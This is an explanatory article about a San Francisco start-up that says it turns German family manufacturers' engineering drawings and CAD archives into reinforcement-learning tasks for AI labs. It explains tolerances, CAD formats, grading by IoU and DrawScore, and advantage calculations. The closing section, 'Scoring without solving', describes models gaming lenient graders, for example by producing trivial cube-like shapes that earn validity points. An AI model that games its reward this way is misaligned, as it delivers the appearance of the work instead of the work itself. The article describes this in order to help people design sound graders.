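# The General Data Company and the sale of German engineering archives to AI labs

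## Engineering drawings, CAD files and how AI models are trained on tasks

The three founders of The General Data Company, a start-up in San Francisco, say they license decades-old drawings and design files from German family manufacturers and turn them into training tasks for AI models. They say they sell the tasks to AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, but they have not named any customers.

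### A flanged bushing on paper

An engineering drawing gives a part's shape, dimensions, permitted deviations, material and finish, so that a workshop can make the part without asking the designer. A flanged bushing, for example, is a short metal sleeve with a wider collar, the flange, at one end. A fitter presses the sleeve into a hole in a machine housing, and a shaft turns inside the sleeve. The flange keeps the sleeve from sliding through the hole. When the bushing wears out, the owner can replace it cheaply and keep the housing. The sizes below are typical for such a part but don't come from a real drawing.

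Because the bushing is round, one view is enough. The draughtsman shows it from the side, cut open along its axis so that the hole through the middle (the bore) is visible. Five dimensions define the shape, apart from a small bevel that helps the sleeve into the housing: a bore of 20 mm, an outside diameter of 26 mm, a flange 32 mm across and 3 mm thick, and an overall length of 20 mm. A gearbox housing would need several views, and their layout matters. European drawings usually place the view from the left on the right of the main view, while American drawings place it on the left. A reader who confuses the two conventions can end up with a mirror image of the part.

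No machine cuts a bore of exactly 20 mm. The causes of deviation include heat distortion, worn tools and poor machine settings, according to *Learning-based 3D CAD model generation in mechanical engineering* (Baumeister, Bönsch and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI-generated part models. The designer therefore gives each dimension a tolerance, the range within which it may vary before an inspector rejects the part. The designer marks this bore "20 H7" on the drawing, a code from the international system of fits. The H sets where the range sits relative to 20 mm and the 7 sets how wide it is, so the bore may measure from 20.000 to 20.021 mm.

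The drawing gives the sleeve's outside diameter as "26 r6", which means 26.028 to 26.041 mm. A different drawing gives the hole in the housing as "26 H7", or 26.000 to 26.021 mm. Comparing the two shows that the designer wanted the sleeve to be 0.007 to 0.041 mm larger than its hole, so that it has to be pressed in and is then held by friction. With "g6" in place of "r6", the sleeve would look identical in a picture but would be slightly smaller than the hole, so it would drop in by hand and might turn with the shaft.

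Pressing also squeezes the bore slightly, so a designer may add a note for the workshop to finish the bore after fitting. The flange thickness and overall length need less precision and have no tolerance codes of their own. A line near the edge of the sheet refers to a standard for general tolerances, whose medium grade allows ±0.1 mm on the 3 mm flange and ±0.2 mm on the 20 mm length.

The drawing also specifies surface finish. "Ra 0.8" beside the bore limits its average roughness to 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre, because a shaft has to run in it. The flange rim can stay as the lathe left it. Older German drawings mark finish with rows of small triangles, with more triangles for a smoother surface, and a reader has to know the old standard to convert them into numbers. Material names have also changed. A bearing bronze listed as CuSn7Zn4Pb7-C on a current drawing may appear as "Rg 7" on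 an old one.

The material is usually listed in the title block, the ruled box in the bottom right-hand corner, along with the part's name and number, the scale, the firm, and the names of the people who drew and checked the sheet. The revision record, a small table nearby, has a letter, a date and a few words for every change since the first issue. An entry for the bushing might be "b, 14.3.83, 26 r6 was 26 p6". Under the old code the sleeve could be as little as 0.001 mm larger than its hole, and somebody had presumably seen sleeves work loose. The table would record the correction, but the reason for it may survive only in a letter or a retired engineer's memory.

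The information on a sheet is therefore scattered. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing AI models) on the reading of large drawings. It notes that answering an engineering question can require finding fine details in several distant regions of the sheet and matching them to the right object. Even for the bushing, a reader needs both the "20" in the view and the general tolerance at the edge of the page to know how long the part may be.

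### The same part as a CAD file

A CAD (computer-aided design) file holds a part or an assembly as exact geometry. According to Baumeister and colleagues, the usual method is to store the surfaces that enclose the solid, the edges where surfaces meet and the corners where edges meet. The surfaces must join without gaps or loose edges so that the solid has a definite volume. The bushing has six surfaces, not counting the bevel: three cylinders (bore, sleeve and flange rim) and three flat rings. Each cylinder is stored exactly, with an axis and a radius, whereas a mesh of the kind common in computer games would approximate it with many small flat facets. A program can calculate from the exact solid that the bushing contains about 5.2 cubic centimetres of metal, or some 45 grams of bronze.

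Many CAD files also contain the steps the designer took to build the solid. For the bushing, one designer could sketch half of the cross-section, an L shape, and revolve it around the axis. Another might make a disc 32 mm across, add a 26 mm cylinder and cut a 20 mm hole through both. The finished solids would be identical, and in general nobody can tell from the shape alone which method the designer used.

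The steps make the part easier to change. If the file includes them, an engineer can change the bore diameter from 20 mm to 22 mm and the program rebuilds everything that depends on it. Without them, the engineer has to move surfaces directly, which Baumeister and colleagues call difficult and often unreliable. The steps also preserve some of the designer's intent, such as keeping the sleeve wall 3 mm thick whatever the bore diameter.

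Whether the steps survive depends largely on the file format. CAD programs save their work in proprietary formats, which can keep the whole history but which other programs may read badly or not at all. Even a newer version of the same program can cause errors. Files from a program discontinued decades ago may need old software, and sometimes an old computer, to open. To avoid these compatibility problems, firms exchange parts in neutral formats, chiefly STEP and the older IGES. These store the final solid without the steps, so a STEP file of the bushing opens as a fixed block with the right shape. Firms also lose history in-house when they convert files or pass a shape between teams.

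A drawing can contain information that the CAD file for the same part lacks. The CAD model may show a bore of exactly 20 mm, while the tolerances, such as "H7" and "r6", and the roughness of the bore appear only on the drawing, unless a designer used a newer CAD system to attach them to the model. The drawing does not record the modelling steps that a CAD file can hold, so a firm that has kept both has a fuller account of the part than either gives alone.

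### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train their models in stages. In pre-training, the lab runs enormous amounts of text, along with images, through the model. The model predicts the next piece of text, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation a little more likely. Most of a model's general knowledge, including any knowledge of machine parts such as bushings, comes from this stage.

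The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and the training program adjusts the model towards those that scored well. In a January 2026 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe environments, the settings in which models attempt these tasks, as central to how the leading labs now train. They cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that models trained on a wide range of checkable tasks develop, without instruction, strategies that look like reasoning. In the same month, Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, wrote that major gains in ability were coming from more computing power for reinforcement learning, while pre-training continued to improve. They had argued for that view since the previous June, so they were not neutral judges of it, but both accounts describe reinforcement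 learning as increasingly important.

A training task is a problem for the model together with the files and tools it needs and a way to score the answer. The tools might be a calculator, a web browser or a CAD program. The grader is whatever does the scoring: a program, another model or a person. For the bushing, a very small task could run:

In an example task, a model must use an attached drawing and a table of fits to find the largest outside diameter at which a sleeve passes inspection. A program checks the answer and accepts only 26.041 mm.

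Suppose the model attempts this eight times and gets it right three times. The training program makes the steps that led to those three answers more likely in future and the steps that led to the other five less likely. The common methods compare attempts with one another, so the model would learn nothing from eight failures or eight successes, and a useful task is therefore one that it solves only some of the time.

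Anthropic uses much the same vocabulary in a January 2026 guide to testing AI agents, which are models that work through a job in many steps. It describes a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a grader as the logic that scores some aspect of the performance. One task can have several graders. The guide is about measuring models, but in training the score also changes the model, so a bad grader does more harm. Anthropic mentions a model that "failed" an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user. If used in training, a grader like that would have pushed the model away from the better solution. Drawings help because much of the information on them is definite. The sleeve passes at 26.041 mm and fails at 26.042 mm, so scoring it requires no subjective judgment. Turning a whole archive into sound tasks is much harder than this example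 suggests.

For pre-training, labs collect material in bulk, much of it from the public web. Paper drawings in a company's filing cabinets and CAD files on its servers are not on the public web. Labs do not publish full lists of their training data, so outsiders cannot say how many factory drawings they have obtained elsewhere and used for training. The public material available to researchers gives some idea of the shortage. Li and colleagues took the drawings for their benchmark from textbooks, handbooks, public repositories and released project documents. Baumeister and colleagues report that DeepCAD, the most widely used research collection of CAD files, contains a substantial number of duplicates, and that many later collections derive from it. Most of the parts in public collections are simple and generic. When the modelling steps are included, they are mostly limited to drawing a flat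 outline and pulling it into a solid, though one newer collection, WHUCAD, has a wider range.

An archive of unseen drawings could be used in pre-training or reinforcement learning. Even a large firm's archive would be a tiny share of the pre-training data. Reinforcement learning can get more out of each drawing, because a model can attempt the same task many times and one drawing can yield several tasks. Li and colleagues, for example, produced 377 questions from 107 sheets. Scarce drawings are therefore a plausible source of tasks, but this doesn't show that training on them would make a model better at engineering.

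### The Mittelstand and its archives

German family manufacturers belong to what Germans call the Mittelstand. *The Economic Significance of Small and Medium-sized Enterprises remains high despite crises* (2025), a release from IfM Bonn, the German research institute for such firms, counts a company as Mittelstand if its owners also manage it, whatever its size. A family firm with two thousand employees can therefore qualify, but a small subsidiary of a large group does not. People also often use the word for small and medium-sized businesses in general. The institute estimates that families owned and ran about 90% of German companies in 2019.

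Official statistics do not record who manages a company, so the available counts go by size. KfW (2026), the German state development bank, counts 3.9 million private firms with a turnover of up to €500 million each and a combined turnover of €5.3 trillion in 2025. Most are in services. *Aktuelle Lage der Industrie im Mittelstand* (Gerstenberger, Abel-Koch and Schwartz, 2025), a KfW study of the industrial firms, puts manufacturers at 5.5% of the total, which comes to roughly 215,000 firms. They account for 15.6% of Mittelstand jobs and, in 2023, made about 46% of its sales abroad.

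Few of them are likely to have a large design office. Six in ten have fewer than five people. The 4.9% with a hundred or more, around 10,000 firms, employ 56% of the workers and are a reasonable place to look for the big archives. Machine building is the most obvious branch. ZEW (2026), an economic research institute in Mannheim, counted 10,486 German machine builders with five or more staff in 2024, including large corporations. They employed 1,174,100 people, about 81% of whom worked for companies that do research and development continuously, compared with 41% in the German economy as a whole.

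None of these figures covers archives, and the number of drawings the firms hold is unknown. Many of the firms are old. The federal economics ministry, called BMWK until 2025, counts family companies "established generations ago" as part of the Mittelstand. Firms keep drawings partly because their machines can run for decades, and a customer who needs a new bushing for a press from 1974 expects the maker to have the drawing. Designers also start new models from old ones. European machinery law requires a maker to keep the technical file, including detailed drawings, for at least ten years after the last machine of a type leaves the factory.

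After that, keeping drawings is easier than finding time to throw them away, since they only take up space. A firm that has kept its drawings since the 1950s may have ink on tracing paper, microfilm, 2D computer drawings from the 1980s and later solid models, sometimes with all four formats used for successive versions of the same part.

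## The General Data Company: what its founders say and what can be checked

The only known published account of The General Data Company is an article by Marcus Schuler on the AI news site Implicator. It appeared on 21 November 2026 and draws on an interview of 6 November. The founders are Nicholas Torabi, the chief executive, Levin Schwab, who runs the technology, and Paul von Redecker. They are based in a rented house on Potrero Hill in San Francisco and call Germany at night. German office hours of eight to five are 11 p.m. to 8 a.m. in California.

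An interview is good evidence of what the founders say they do, but weaker evidence that they have done it, because they need manufacturers and AI labs to take them seriously and a newspaper-style profile helps with that.

### From the archive to the lab

The founders say the business has four steps. The first is finding a manufacturer, and the night calls are part of this step. Family ownership should make it easier. If the owner also manages the firm, one call can reach the person who decides, whereas a large corporation would probably send the request to its legal department. The owner still has to be willing to discuss the firm's drawings with a start-up on another continent.

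The company then licenses the archive. The manufacturer keeps its drawings and can go on using them, so its owner may accept a licence more readily than a sale. But a licence is harder to reverse than the rental of a machine, because a lab cannot easily remove what a model has learned from a drawing. German law separately determines whether the manufacturer may license every document in its archive.

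In the third step the company turns the material into training tasks. A lab that bought plain scans would have to write the problems and graders itself, and would need people who can read old German drawings. A model can't answer a question about a drawing without receiving at least the relevant part of it, so a manufacturer should expect copies to reach the lab unless the company redraws that part or describes it in words.

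Finally, the company sells the tasks. There are only a handful of AI labs, so losing one customer would hurt. But if its contracts allowed it, the company could build a task once and sell it to several labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, a short drive from the company's address in Potrero Hill, but that is not evidence that either has bought anything.

### Ninety years of nails

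The founders' example of a promising archive is the ninety years of records kept by a century-old nail maker, which would go back to about 1936.

A nail is harder to make than to draw. The drawing contains little more than a diameter, a length and the shapes of the head and point. To make the nail, a machine pulls wire from a coil, grips it, strikes the end to form a head and pinches off a point, hundreds of times a minute. If the wire is too hard, the heads can split. As the tools wear, the nails change shape, and somebody has to decide when to stop the machine.

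Suppose the foreman wrote in a shift book that heads began to split after the firm changed its wire supplier, and that the splitting stopped when the firm changed back. An AI model has probably read several metallurgy textbooks that explain why hard wire splits, but it is much less likely to have read the shift book. The entry records a fault on a particular machine, the remedy the workshop tried and the result. Someone writing a training task could describe the fault to a model, ask for the likely cause and check the answer against what the workshop found.

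This is the strongest argument for the founders' idea. To produce new problems of this kind, a lab would have to run machines and spoil material, whereas the nail maker has already made its mistakes. Some results also take years to appear. If a coating rusted after ten years on a roof, the complaint may be in the files, and a lab could not quickly repeat that test. OpenAI has also acknowledged a gap, saying that its own model missed manufacturing details, including tolerances, in work on a prototype device.

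The case depends on what the ninety years of records contain. Order books and invoices would fit the description just as well as shift books but would be of little use for teaching engineering. Even technical records often give a decision without the reason for it, like the bushing drawing on which someone changed p6 to r6. A task writer could ask a model to reproduce that change but could not show that it was the best one.

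Old drawings can also be out of date. A German drawing from the 1960s may call for a gasket of "It" material, which contained asbestos, and Germany banned asbestos in 1993. A grader that took its answers from that drawing would reward a model for choosing a banned material. Someone who knows both the old practice and the current rules would have to check such tasks, which makes an old archive more expensive to use than its size suggests.

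### Why German and old formats

The founders see an opportunity in firms whose records are in German and in old formats. Such records can be misread even when every word is translated correctly. German nail makers, for example, traditionally gave the diameter in tenths of a millimetre and the length in whole millimetres, so "31 × 80" means a nail 3.1 mm thick and 80 mm long. A translator who didn't know this could describe the nail as 31 mm thick.

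Handwriting can also make the records hard to read. Schools taught the old German script until 1941, and people who had learned it went on using it for decades. Most Germans today cannot read it without practice, so notes in a shift book from 1950 may need a specialist, even where the drawings beside them have clear standard lettering. Later records can be hard to use when the program that made a file no longer runs.

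All this keeps out buyers who want clean files in English. It also reduces what a manufacturer can earn from its archive, because a firm that cannot open its own files cannot sell them directly to a lab. The founders propose to do the tedious work of making the files usable for labs. If few others are willing to do it, the founders can license material that competitors have passed over.

Language alone would not protect such a business for long, because current AI models translate German well and a richer competitor, such as the data supplier micro1, could hire German engineers. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, reported that micro1 planned to spend the $1bn within twelve months. A competitor would find it harder to win an owner's trust quickly, and harder still to get round a licence that barred the manufacturer from dealing with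 anyone else. It is not known whether The General Data Company has any such licences.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz urged companies in October 2026 to make their data available for AI development, according to EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models*. His appeal may help the founders or their rivals, since an owner who follows it has possible partners other than a start-up in California.

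### Which claims have outside support

Outside sources support the founders' claim that a market exists, but not their account of the company's role in it. The micro1 plan is one sign that private company records have buyers. *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* (Shao, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports another: micro1 offered $12.5 million for the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, competing with a bid from Google. An airline's records are very different from a nail maker's, and the offer doesn't indicate what a German archive would sell for. But the seller, two of the bidders and a price are publicly known in the Spirit case, while none of the equivalents are known for The General Data Company.

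The table sorts the claims, along with the assumptions behind them, by the support they have.

| Claim or question | Support |
|---|---|
| The company licenses archives from German family manufacturers | Founders' statement only |
| It turns them into training tasks | Founders' statement only |
| It sells the tasks to AI labs | Founders' statement only |
| A century-old nail maker keeps ninety years of records | Founders' statement only |
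| Reinforcement learning on tasks matters more and more to labs | Outside support: Barber and Denain; Kourabi and Patel |
| AI companies want private company records | Outside support: Constantin; Shao |
| Germany has many manufacturers large enough to hold big archives | Outside support for the number of firms (Gerstenberger and colleagues), none for the archives |
| Customers, manufacturers, funding, prices, number of drawings, licence terms | Undisclosed |

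A start-up can have ordinary reasons for keeping the last row private. Naming its manufacturers would give competitors a list of companies to contact, and a manufacturer may not want its own customers to learn that an AI lab has its drawings. The silence is therefore not evidence against the founders, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the company has several paying labs or is still looking for its first.

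### Evidence for the undisclosed points

**Customers.** A lab could confirm that it has bought tasks, or the founders could show a contract and proof of payment. A repeat order would be more convincing than a first one, because a lab may buy a small batch to try it out. Lab publications are unlikely to help. European Union rules require developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary can describe licensed data in broad terms without naming a small supplier.

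The simplest confirmation would be a statement from a manufacturer that has licensed its archive. Its published accounts would probably not be enough. A small German limited company has to publish a balance sheet but not its profit and loss account, and a medium-sized one may combine its sales and several other items into a single figure. In either case, the accounts might not show a licence fee separately. Many family partnerships in which an owner is personally liable publish no accounts.

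**Funding.** American start-ups that raise money privately often have to file a notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of the first sale of securities. The form lists the amount sold and the executives, but not the investors. Some companies use an exemption that doesn't require the notice, so the founders could have raised money even if no form is on file.

Anyone searching the registers needs the company's exact legal name, which may differ from its trading name. Craft's *General Data* profiles a similarly named but unrelated Cincinnati business that has sold labels, printers and barcode scanners since 1981. A California filing that listed Torabi, Schwab or von Redecker as an officer would identify the right company and confirm that it legally exists, but not that it has done any business.

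An invoice would confirm the price per task only if it gave the number of tasks as well as the total. Whether the buyer had paid for exclusive use would also matter, since a lab should pay more for a task that its rivals cannot have. An asking price would be much weaker evidence than a completed sale.

An independent person could check the number of drawings by counting the files, but would first have to decide what to count. A bushing with one original drawing and four revisions might count as one part or five drawings, and a scanned parts list might count as a page but not as a drawing. A useful inventory would count parts, drawings and pages separately and remove duplicates. It would also state how many sheets are legible and how many the company has already used for tasks, because a large licensed archive may contain little usable material.

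The founders could publish their licence terms, either as a template contract or as a signed one with the names blacked out. A manufacturer would want to know whether it receives a single payment or a share of each sale, and whether it may license the same drawings to someone else. It would also need to know which labs may receive copies and what happens to them when the licence ends. The last point matters most for parts the manufacturer still makes, because a competitor could use a leaked drawing to copy them.

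The founders could provide some evidence without naming anyone. With a manufacturer's permission, they could publish one finished task, including the drawing and the grader, for engineers to judge. That would not prove a sale, but it would show whether the company can do the third step of its business, which the archives' value to a lab depends on.

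## How an old drawing can become a training task

The General Data Company has not published its method, but researchers have published several ways to turn drawings and CAD files into tasks that a program can score. A start-up with a licensed archive would have to solve the same problems. *MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with 20,778 questions built from 3,281 mechanical drawings and used to test and train models. Its drawings came from textbooks, handbooks and design platforms, and it does not cover old blueprints or company-specific drafting habits. A German archive would therefore need more preparation than the *MechVQA* collection did.

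### Preparing the sheet

A paper drawing needs a scan sharp enough to distinguish a 6 from an 8 in lettering a few millimetres high. Kou and colleagues first had experts discard incomplete sheets and poor scans. The oldest sheets in an archive are the most likely to fail such a check, so the company would have to discard them or pay someone to redraw them. Paper also shrinks and stretches with damp, so measuring lines on the scan is a risky way to recover a missing dimension. Some lines were never drawn to scale, and German draughtsmen underline a dimension when the drawn length doesn't match it.

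An old CAD file needs a program that can still open it. Someone then exports the solid to a neutral format such as STEP and compares its volume with the original's, because a surface can go missing in the conversion. For the flanged bushing, the volume should be about 5.2 cubic centimetres before and after. The export drops the modelling steps, so it makes sense to keep the original file too.

The next step is to turn the dimensions and symbols into data. Scheibel's master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Automatic Extraction of Dimensioning Requirements from Engineering Drawings*, set out to do this for quality control. *From Drawings to Decisions* (2025) reports that general-purpose AI models often struggle with rotated symbols, stylised lettering and crowded layouts. It proposes a system in which one model finds each annotation, at any angle, and another converts it into structured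 data.

For the bushing, the result would be a short table with entries such as "outside diameter, 26 mm, r6". A single misreading, say "16" for "r6", would spoil every task that used the entry. Kou and colleagues ran text recognition, used other AI models to add details about each sheet, and then had graduate students with mechanical training check the result. A program can catch some errors more cheaply, such as a tolerance code that does not exist or a bore wider than the sleeve around it.

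The next step is to remove names. The title block has the names of the people who drew and checked the sheet, and a drawing made for one customer may also have that customer's logo or part number. Blacking out the whole block would also remove the material and scale, so someone has to clear it field by field. Other names are easier to miss. The revision record may contain initials, a cast housing may have a logo modelled into its surface, and the header of a STEP file has fields for the author and organisation. Even then, a competitor may recognise a distinctive part from its shape.

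### Choosing a question and hiding the answer

A good question has an answer that somebody can check. "What is the smallest outside diameter that passes inspection?" has one answer, 26.028 mm, but people would disagree about whether the bushing is sensible.

Kou and colleagues used AI models to write many of their questions. A different model compared each question with the drawing and accepted, rewrote or rejected it. Several strong models then answered the remaining questions, and the researchers kept a question only if a clear majority agreed on the answer. Experts audited a sample. The method is cheap, but it depends on the models already being right more often than not. Several models might all read "31 × 80" on a nail drawing as a nail 31 mm thick, and that mistake would become the official answer. An archive might teach a model something new about old German conventions, but a majority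 vote is least reliable on those questions, so someone who knows the conventions needs to check the answers.

What the company has to hide depends on the question. In a reading task the value stays on the sheet, and the company only has to keep the answer key out of the model's reach. In a design task it also has to remove the original solution, which may appear in several places. If the question is how to stop a sleeve working loose, the task writer must take "r6" off the view and also delete the line "26 r6 was 26 p6" from the revision record. A later version of the drawing in the same folder would give the answer away, as would a web browser if the part is in an online catalogue. For a public benchmark of 81 mechanical parts, Hugging Face's *CADGenBench (Inputs)* provides the drawings and starting files while the correct solids stay in a private collection. (Hugging Face is a company that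 hosts AI models and data.)

The tools also change what a task measures. To convert the old finish triangles into roughness values, a model has to remember the old standard unless the task includes a conversion table it can apply. A model may also need to zoom in, because small print can become illegible when software shrinks a large sheet to fit the model's input. Many researchers build shapes with CadQuery, a library that lets a short Python program construct an exact solid. *CAD-bench*, a benchmark by anonymous authors, accepts either a program written in one go or a finished STEP file that a model has produced in a Linux workspace, where it can test and correct its work.

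### Four kinds of task

**Reading a value.** The question about the smallest outside diameter is one example. The grader is a program that compares the reply with 26.028 mm. It must read "26,028" as the same number, because German drawings use a decimal comma. It also needs a suitable margin of error. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accepts answers within 5% when it asks for a ratio between two dimensions, but the same margin on the sleeve would wrongly accept a diameter of 27 mm.

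Answers in words are harder to score. Kou and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether a reply meant the same as the correct answer. When they instead scored replies by how many words they shared with the correct answer, the model being trained drifted towards short, poorly supported replies and ended up less accurate than with any other grader they tried.

The model reads the bushing drawing and writes a CAD program that builds the part. The grader runs the program, checks that it produces a closed solid, and compares that solid with a correct one. Any sequence of steps that produces the right part should pass.

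This task needs a correct solid for comparison, and a firm with only paper has none. For *Ortho2CAD*, Joglekar, Regmi and colleagues (2026) had plenty of CAD models but few drawings, so they wrote software that produced more than a million drawings from CAD models. Those drawings give only the part's overall length, width and height, so an AI model has to work out other dimensions, such as the inner diameter of a hollow cylinder, from their proportion to a dimension on the sheet. The researchers also dimensioned 100 drawings by hand, and every AI model they tested did worse on these, possibly because it mistook dimension lines for edges of the part. An archive with real drawings and the matching CAD files would supply both the drawings and the solids, so no drawings would have to be generated. For parts that exist only on paper, an engineer would have to build each reference solid.

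**Changing a design to meet a new requirement.** The customer's new shaft is 22 mm thick, so the model has to adapt the bushing without changing the housing. The grader can measure the new solid to check that the bore is between 22.000 and 22.021 mm, the outside diameter is still between 26.028 and 26.041 mm, and the flange has not changed. These checks would accept solutions that the original designer did not think of. A grader that compared the attempt only with the firm's own redesign might mark down a different design that worked equally well.

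Revision records are a good source of such tasks because each entry marks a change made to a real part. The task writer still has to find out which requirement led to the change.

**Finding the error that would stop production.** Kou and colleagues had experts edit correct drawings in CAD software. The experts deleted necessary dimensions, added redundant ones, and put in wrong sizes or symbols. Because they had planted each error, they knew the correct answer. On the bushing, an expert could replace "r6" with "g6" and ask what would go wrong in assembly. The grader should require the location, the fault and a correction, because guesses on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time if half the drawings were faulty. The set also needs some correct drawings, or a model would learn to report an error every time.

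Old drawings can also contain errors that nobody planted. A model that found a real one would lose marks for it, much as a better solution failed the test in the Anthropic example. Someone who knows the trade therefore has to check the answers marked wrong before the task goes to a lab. Errors that a workshop found would make better material than planted ones, provided the firm wrote them down.

### Why a shape score is not enough

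Researchers who ask models to rebuild parts often score the result by intersection over union, or IoU. For a correct solid A and an attempted solid B:

**IoU = volume shared by A and B / volume covered by A and B together**

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical solids and 0 for solids that do not overlap. A program can calculate it for any pair of shapes, and a nearly correct shape gets a partial score, which helps a model that is still learning. Joglekar and colleagues used IoU as the only score in their reinforcement learning.

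The weakness of IoU is that it barely changes when a small feature is missing, because the feature has little volume. A steel plate of 100 × 100 × 20 mm with one 6 mm bolt hole has an IoU of 0.997 with the same plate without the hole. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *DrawScore* that a missing hole half as wide and half as deep lowers IoU by one-eighth as much, because volume falls with the cube of size. Their own score, DrawScore, projects both solids into three views, as on an engineering drawing, and compares the lines. With this score, a missing hole half the size lowers the result by about half as much.

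Both scores were tested on 1,188 parts that AI systems had built. Of the 1,007 parts with an IoU of at least 0.95, 190 had a DrawScore below 0.95. Of the 827 parts with a DrawScore of at least 0.95, only 10 had an IoU below 0.95. The AI systems mostly got the bulk of the part right and made their remaining mistakes in details such as slots.

DrawScore might also suit archives that have no CAD files, since it can compare an attempt directly with the input drawing. But Chen and colleagues tested this only with clean computer-generated lines, and someone would first have to convert a scanned sheet into such lines.

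Neither score is precise enough for a fit. For example, a drawing might specify the fit "H7/g6" for a pin 25 mm in diameter and 100 mm long that has to slide into a hole. For diameters above 18 mm and up to 30 mm, the standard ISO 286 sets an H7 range that starts at the nominal size and is 0.021 mm wide, so the hole may measure 25.000 to 25.021 mm. The g6 range ends 0.007 mm below the nominal size and is 0.013 mm wide, so the pin may measure 24.980 to 24.993 mm. Any permitted pin is therefore 0.007 to 0.041 mm smaller than any permitted hole.

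Suppose a model builds the pin at 25.030 mm. Even the largest permitted hole is 0.009 mm too small for it, so the pin cannot go in without force. To find the IoU, take a correct pin from the middle of the range, 24.9865 mm, and place the two on the same axis. The thinner pin lies entirely inside the thicker one, so the shared volume is that of the thinner pin and the combined volume is that of the thicker. A cylinder's volume is π/4 × diameter² × length. The π/4 and the length cancel out, which leaves:

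**IoU = (24.9865 / 25.030)² = 0.9965, or about 0.997**

A higher pass mark would not solve the problem. The medium grade of general tolerances allows ±0.3 mm on a length of 100 mm, so a pin 99.7 mm long and 24.980 mm thick would pass inspection. Its IoU with the same reference is 0.997 × (24.980 / 24.9865)² = 0.99648. The pin that does not fit scores 0.99653, so any pass mark high enough to reject it would also reject the good pin.

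DrawScore would not separate them either. By default it has a positional tolerance of 0.5% of the part's diagonal, or about half a millimetre for this pin, and the surface of the oversized pin is only 0.022 mm out of place. The grader has to measure the diameter and compare it with the limits:

```
if the solid is not closed:               score = 0
else if diameter < 24.980 or > 24.993:    score = 0
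else if length < 99.7 or > 100.3:         score = 0
else if IoU with the reference < 0.99:    score = 0
else:                                     score = 1
```

The IoU line is only a coarse check for missing or extra material. *CAD-bench* similarly uses comparisons with a reference solid to mark down large deviations, and checks dimensions, threads and function separately.

Many designers model a pin at exactly 25.000 mm and write "g6" beside it. This grader would fail that pin for being 0.007 mm too thick, so the instructions have to tell the model to build the pin within the allowed range. Alternatively, they could ask for the nominal size and the tolerance code, which the grader would check separately.

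The score also depends on how the grader aligns the two solids. A correct part lying on its side can score badly, so graders usually rotate and shift the attempt first. Joglekar and colleagues also scale both solids to a common size, so a pin twice as long and twice as thick as the correct one would score 1. Chen and colleagues did the same in their training runs because the model often got the size wrong, and without scaling every attempt in a group could have scored zero. Hugging Face's public benchmark rotates and shifts parts but never scales them, and a production task needs that stricter rule.

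Some graders test fit and movement directly. Hugging Face's *Metrics*, the guide to scoring that benchmark, gives 40% of the weight to overall shape, 40% to the features that have to fit other parts, and 20% to the number of pieces, through-holes and internal cavities. If two bolt holes and a slot have to fit the same fixture, the group gets the lowest of their three scores. *CAD-bench* simulates gearboxes to see whether they turn. In its agent tests, one gearbox came out as a valid solid in 96.9% of attempts but averaged only 4% for function.

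### One training update

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the pin, and the grader gives two of them a score of 1 and the other six a score of 0. A common method of reinforcement learning, which Kou and colleagues used in a refined form, then works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of its group:

**advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation**

The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean, is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) = 0.433. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failed one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

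The training program then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the two successful attempts, with a weight of 1.73, and less likely to produce the text of the six failures, with a weight of 0.58. Kou and colleagues limit how much one update can change the model, which keeps training stable. The adjusted model then produces the next group of attempts.

This method gives every piece of text in an attempt the same advantage. If a successful attempt contained a wrong calculation that happened not to matter, the update would make that calculation more likely too. Unless the grader consistently rewards the bad step, such accidents should largely cancel out over many groups, because a bad step leads to failure more often than to success.

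If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so no attempt has an advantage. (The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the task, although the lab has still paid for the computing. Kou and colleagues discard such groups and sample again.

A task's value therefore depends partly on its difficulty. If a model solves a task 25% of the time, about 90% of groups of eight attempts will contain both passes and failures. If it solves the task 1% of the time, only about 8% will, and the lab would have to run about thirteen groups to get one useful update. A seller can estimate the success rate by running each task many times on a public model. However, the lab may be training a stronger model, and a task that is hard enough now may be too easy within months.

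Partial scores such as IoU rarely produce a group of identical results, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. If seven pins score 0.997 and one scores 0.998, the last gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only correct answer among eight. As the pin example showed, a difference that small does not indicate which pin fits. Joglekar and colleagues also sample eight attempts per drawing, but they subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The pin that scored 0.998 would get an advantage of less than 0.001 and hardly affect the model.

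### Scoring without solving

Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scores well, including tricks that earn points without any engineering. The company would have to check each task for such tricks before selling it.

A grader that rewards any working CAD program can push a model towards trivial shapes such as a cube, according to *ConCAD* (2026). Chen and colleagues measured a milder form of this effect. When they rewarded a model only for producing a valid solid, the share of valid solids rose from 75% to 87%, but the average surface match fell from 0.307 to 0.191. *From Intent to Execution* (2025) describes a safer scheme, in which a program earns a point for running without errors and gets no points for geometry if it fails to run. Even then, the point for running has to be small compared with the points for getting the part right.

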